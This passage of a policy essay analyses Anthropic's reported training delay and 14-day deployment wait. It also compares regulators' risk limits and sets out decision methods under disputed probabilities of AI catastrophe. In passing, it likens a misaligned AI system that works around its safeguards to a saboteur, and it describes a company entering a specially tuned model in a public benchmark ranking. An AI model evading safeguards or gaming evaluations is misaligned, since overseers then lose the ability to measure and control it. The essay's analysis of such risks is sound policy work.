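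Amodei's critics mostly accept that choices affect the risk but doubt that his would reduce it enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that competent management and moderate caution can make AI safe. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement.

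### Whether the 25% contributed

At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He could hold that estimate and still reject the comparison to rolling dice, if he thinks that careful choices would avoid most of the risk.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, uses figures like Amodei's to explain why Anthropic doesn't stop. Suppose AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The argument depends on that gap of 20 percentage points. Someone who put the risk at 25% no matter who built AI would not have this reason to stay in the race. The benefit of continuing also shrinks if Anthropic might lose anyway. If continuing raised its chance of getting there first by 50 percentage points, it would lower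 the risk by 10 points, minus any risk added by speeding up the race.

There is no public evidence that the 25% figure affected the delay. Amodei had given the figure more than a year earlier, and Anthropic kept building more capable models afterward. RogerDearnaley says Amodei has repeatedly given estimates of 15–25%. If these estimates were fairly stable while his view of slowing down changed, other things must explain the change, such as faster progress, the Hugging Face incident and more useful models to study. He may also have become more worried without publishing a new number.

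Internal records could provide more evidence, such as a cut-off that Anthropic's leaders had set in advance, or minutes showing that a higher estimate led them to choose a longer delay. It would also help to know whether executives with much lower estimates supported the same delay. January offers another test. If security and alignment meet the new standard but Anthropic waits longer because its leaders have become more pessimistic overall, their headline estimate probably mattered. If Anthropic resumes as soon as the standard is met, the standard is enough to explain the delay.

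Even then, a high probability may have influenced the standard itself. But a lower estimate within the plausible range probably wouldn't have changed the decision if Anthropic counted the harm to everyone. Suppose the delay costs $10 billion and the possible loss is again valued at $8,000 trillion. At a 25% risk, the delay is worthwhile if it removes just one part in 200,000 of the danger. At 0.38%, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100, it has to remove about one part in 3,000. At either probability, someone confident that the delay would help even slightly could support it, and someone who thought it would hand the lead to a careless rival could oppose it.

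Anthropic also had commercial and political reasons to look responsible. Its shares had begun trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A new Congress interested in regulating AI was due to take office in January. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose that deception. Neither offered evidence. Records of how Anthropic had planned to use its computers in November and December would be more informative than either argument.

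### How much time the measures would buy

Within two days of the announcement, forecasters estimated how much Anthropic's measures would slow AI progress. Besides the training delay, the company had promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60–90 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland calculated the effects on several milestones. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

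| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
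| 60–90-day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The training delay appears to achieve so little because it happens once and other research continues. During the six weeks, Anthropic's staff and existing models can still find better methods, which the new model can use when training starts. Lifland thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low.

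A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects accumulate. Researchers must use an older model during each wait, which slows their work on the next model and delays it too. If this made research 10% slower over a period that would otherwise have lasted 300 days, the same work would take 333 days. A 14-day wait can therefore delay a distant milestone by more than a month. According to Gould and Bostock, the effect is limited because the best model already in use is only slightly worse than the new one.

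Lifland's estimates for a waiting period assume much more than Anthropic has promised. His 14-day figures assume that the wait applies throughout the period when AI is accelerating its own development. His 60–90-day figures assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic has promised an experiment at one company that covers only models that advance the frontier. All of Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges.

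In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation. He assumed that Anthropic would build six more generations before losing control and that all progress would stop during each 14-day wait, which gives a total of 84 days. This is more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure, mainly because they assume that research continues during the waits. Häggström considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate, and thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

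Lifland's estimates agree fairly well with Gould and Bostock's, but they aren't independent, since both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. That model assumes that computing power follows a fixed path and that AI's research judgement improves quickly. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant in which AI improves much more slowly at one part of research, judging whether a good test result reflects anything of real value. With no waiting periods, this moved the projected automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. Changing one uncertain assumption thus shifted the date by 20 months, almost five times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. The model may still be better at estimating a policy's effect than at predicting dates, but nobody can check that yet.

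Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing how far the delay could set Anthropic back in the race, while Lifland was estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive. The two can differ if a rival reaches the same capabilities in the meantime. But if research during the delay is productive enough that Anthropic falls only a few days behind, the delay sets it back less than Amodei suggests.

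None of these figures measures how much the chance of catastrophe would fall. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed waits would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. That is a fair criticism of the waits as a way to gain time, but the training delay could also reduce the risk by making the next model safer. If Anthropic used the six weeks to close a security hole that would otherwise have let spies steal the model, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrived only two days later. A much longer delay might achieve little if the company's security and alignment were no better in January.

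The value of a 14-day wait likewise depends on what Anthropic does during it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies use each new model only for safety testing during a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The developer would first send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, so that it couldn't test one version and use another. Anthropic has promised only to keep each new model out of capabilities research for 14 days, so it could still use the model for other things before testing is complete. Some dangers, such as those from swarms of agents or very long tasks, may also take more than two weeks to appear. A record of the serious problems testers found during each wait, and of how many Anthropic fixed before using the model in research, would be better evidence of reduced risk than the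 length of the wait.

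## Deciding without an agreed probability

Anthropic delayed its next model without an agreed estimate of how much the delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe. Governments often have to act with even less agreement about the danger. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the concerned group's median estimate was more than 150 times the sceptics', even after eight weeks of argument. An official who can't settle such a dispute can still set a limit on the risk society will tolerate, ask experts separately about the evidence for and against catastrophe, look for policies that work reasonably well whoever is right, or agree in advance on what would reopen the question.

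### Limits on tolerable risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE also considers it intolerable for a single industrial site to have more than a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. It based that figure on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

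The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the same bands. ONR's consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) also sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the chance that an accident at a site kills 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has goals instead of limits. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, its main goals since 1986 have been that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, and a plant's operation no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer.

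AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, but some researchers want them to set limits on risk as well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws on other industries to discuss how companies could set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 7% on setting a risk tolerance and recommended that it state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently.

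PC Gamer quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, as saying that the extinction risk people would accept is closer to "1 in 100 million per year". According to NDTV, he has also asked governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence.

The 2022 tournament's median forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 can be compared with these limits by spreading the risk evenly over 78 years. The superforecasters' median comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' to about 1 in 2,600.

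| Limit | Highest yearly chance | Superforecasters' estimate | AI experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE: death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | within the limit | too high |
| HSE: accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | within the limit | too high |
| ONR: accident killing 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | too high | too high |
| Russell: human extinction | 1 in 100 million | too high | too high |

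The disagreement between the two groups changes the decision under HSE's limits, but not under ONR's or Russell's. However, HSE designed its limits for industrial sites, and a limit for 50 deaths is plainly too lax for 8 billion. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular since withdrawn, assumes that accidents with ten times as many deaths should be ten times rarer. Extended to the whole population, that rule would allow a yearly chance of only 1 in 800 billion, and nobody could show that AI met such a standard.

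A risk limit is useful only if there is a credible estimate to compare with it. The college graduates' median answer about extinction by AI was 2% with one wording of the question and 1 in 30 million with the other. Those answers are equivalent to roughly 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 2 billion a year, so the wording alone would determine whether AI met Russell's limit. ONR tells its inspectors to leave very low risks alone only if "the estimation of risk is credible". For a complex plant, engineers calculate the risk from the chance that each safety measure will fail. According to the NRC's history, no method existed for quantifying the safety of the main type of American reactor until a 1975 study. Before then, regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions and several layers of protection.

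Even with such methods, the NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. A misaligned AI system that works around its safeguards is more like a saboteur than a faulty valve, so regulators may lack a credible estimate for the danger that worries them most. Nuclear and workplace regulators have fallbacks. HSE expects operators to follow established good practice regardless of their risk estimates, and when ONR inspectors don't know how likely a hazard is, they may focus on how much damage it could do. Capability thresholds for AI similarly focus on potential damage.

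An absolute limit would still have one advantage over comparing each model with its rivals. If each model only has to be no more dangerous than the others, total risk can rise without any developer breaking a rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "boiling frog" problem.

HSE admits that its own upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries are far safer than the limits require. More often, an operator within the tolerable band has to explain what else it could do to reduce the risk and why it hasn't. It must adopt a reasonable measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The withdrawn circular mentions a suggestion that operators near the upper limit should pay up to ten times what a measure's benefits are worth. In the threshold formula, a factor of ten would divide the threshold probability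 by ten, so the earlier action that cost 20 and removed a tenth of the risk would be required above 2% instead of 20%. Even in a system known for its numerical limits, then, most decisions depend on what a particular measure would achieve.

### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts also report Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

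In Lohn's example, a six-sided die has one face with a star, two blank faces, and three faces that nobody has seen. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one face definitely has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might have stars too. Someone who assumed that the unseen faces were like the seen ones would put the probability at 1/3.

To apply this to AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. Then

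Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C/(C + N).

Two experts can both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% for very different reasons.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die shows a star | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Well-informed expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Poorly informed expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

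A policymaker who trusted the well-informed expert could compare 25% with the threshold for each measure and choose. More research into the probability would be a waste of money, because the expert has nothing left to learn. A little more evidence could change the poorly informed expert's 25% a great deal. If C rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, the probability would be 40%. Lohn's three numbers don't show whether research could produce an answer in time, but if it could, a policymaker who had only this expert's advice should value research and easily reversed measures more.

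Lohn suggests that high Plausibility might motivate "more aggressive policy action", but it shouldn't do so on its own. The poorly informed expert must also give a Plausibility of 99.9% to *no* catastrophe, and high Plausibility for both outcomes just expresses ignorance.

The measures are more useful for identifying what people disagree about. Lohn shows that the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% are mathematically compatible with the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The groups would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe was and how much they didn't know. The reasons they gave suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but nobody asked them for these numbers. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities and add two questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against catastrophe, which would take little extra effort.

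One objection is that decisions still require a probability, and the conversion to one is arbitrary. Lohn's formula ignores the part the expert doesn't know. Dividing that part equally between catastrophe and survival would raise the poorly informed expert's probability of catastrophe from 25% to 49.9%. A bettor with such vague views could refuse to bet on catastrophe at any price between 0.1 and 99.7 cents on the dollar, but a government can't refuse to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice.

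Combining several experts' judgments is harder still. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both treat the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead count the remainder as evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variation "an important shortcoming". He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, though he thinks clearer communication matters more than accuracy here.

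### Policies that work at high and low risk

Planners who prepare for climate change and natural disasters often use robust decision making, which starts from the available policies rather than from an agreed probability. They test each policy against many plausible futures and several measures of success, then look for one that does acceptably well in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method largely untested for advanced AI.

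Minimax regret is a simple rule for choosing a policy without an agreed probability. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it turns out than the best available policy for that future. The rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a catastrophe would again cost 1,000 units, and some experts put the risk without new measures at 0.1% and others at 25%. Better security and testing would cost 2, bring 3 in ordinary benefits, such as fewer data thefts, and remove 10% of the risk. Slowing AI development now would cost 40 and remove 50% of the risk. A government could also spend 5 on preparing to slow down, then slow down only if a warning showed that the risk was high. That later slowdown would cost another 40 and remove 40% of the risk.

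| Policy | Net benefit if risk is 0.1% | Net benefit if risk is 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Security and testing | 1.1 | 26 | 59 |
| Slow down now | −39.5 | 85 | 40.6 |
| Prepare, and slow down if warned | −5 | 55 | 30 |

Security and testing is the only option that is better than doing nothing at both levels of risk, so it is the sort of policy Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. But if the risk is 25%, slowing down now is better by 59 units. A government that accepted only policies that are good at any risk level would rule out the best response to a high risk. It could safely use that standard to decide what to do first, but not to reject all other policies.

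Minimax regret favours preparing to slow down. The rule ignores how likely the high estimate is to be right, so it would favour the same policy if only one expert in a thousand believed that estimate. It also depends heavily on which estimates go into the table. If the highest credible figure were 10% instead of 25%, security and testing would be the best of the four policies at both ends of the range. People who disagree about the probability could therefore have the same argument about which estimates to include.

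A rough probability can be enough to choose between the policies. Someone who cares about the average result should choose security and testing if the 25% estimate has less than about a 17% chance of being right, and slowing down now if it has more than about a 53% chance. Between those figures, preparing is best. Officials who agree that the chance is between 20% and 50% can therefore choose preparing without agreeing on an exact figure.

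Sarma and colleagues at RAND similarly distinguish policies that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives from those whose value depends on its timing. They think governments should build technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination, whether such AI is expected in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if such AI may come soon. The researchers also warn against assuming that too much preparation is always safer than too little. Early rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research, and people can use the possibility of catastrophe to defend almost any precautionary spending.

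### Triggers for reconsidering a policy

Preparing to slow down works only if the warning comes in time and the government acts on it. If each has a 90% chance, the plan works 81% of the time, and its average net benefit at the high level of risk falls from 55 to about 44. Slowing down now would then have a smaller maximum regret than preparing to slow down.

RAND recommends setting concrete indicators in advance that would make officials reconsider their plans, such as AI completing, without human help, software projects that last several weeks, or AI largely automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners who had assumed slow progress should revise that assumption. Officials could combine these indicators with RAND's advice to plan for several scenarios and ask forecasters about particular policies. For example, a ministry could ask now how much compulsory outside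 testing would reduce the risk if AI were doing half of AI research, and have the answer ready if that happened.

The right indicator depends on the policy. RAND thinks security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, before companies release it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments need years to set up retraining and benefit programmes, so they have to build them beforehand.

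A trigger can easily come too late when AI is improving quickly. Suppose the length of software project that AI can complete doubles every four months, a new safeguard takes a year to build, and the safeguard will be needed once AI can complete 16-week projects. That length will double three times while developers build the safeguard, so they have to start when AI can complete two-week projects. A trigger set at 16 weeks would leave a year without the safeguard.

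Officials can also explain away a trigger. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone caused a dramatic change in policy. They think that the right capability level is hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute its importance when AI reaches it, and that the best response will depend on circumstances nobody can foresee. They therefore advise against automatic "trip wires" and would use indicators to prompt a new assessment rather than a predetermined response.

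The asteroid planners' experience supports this approach for costly decisions, since they had good reason to wait even after the chance of impact passed their trigger. But the planners had no stake in the decision, whereas AI companies have a stake in theirs. Anthropic's July clarification of its automated research threshold may have been sensible, but a company that interprets its own threshold as its models approach it has an incentive to find that they haven't reached it.

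Companies may also influence the measurements. RAND describes how Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, different from the one it released, in a public ranking of chatbots. Meta wanted a high score, but a developer would want a low one if a high score triggered costly requirements. RAND recommends that independent organisations keep developing new tests with hidden questions, and that officials compare several imperfect indicators instead of relying on one.

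Nuclear regulators face a similar problem when an operator asks to run a plant at higher risk for a limited time. ONR allows this if the operator can justify it, but the short duration isn't enough on its own. It also tells inspectors to be cautious if the operator keeps extending the period because it hasn't finished the work needed to bring the risk back down. Governments could make AI triggers harder to ignore by having extra safeguards take effect on a fixed date once an indicator passes the agreed level, unless officials publish their reasons for holding off. Officials could still use their judgement, as RAND wants.
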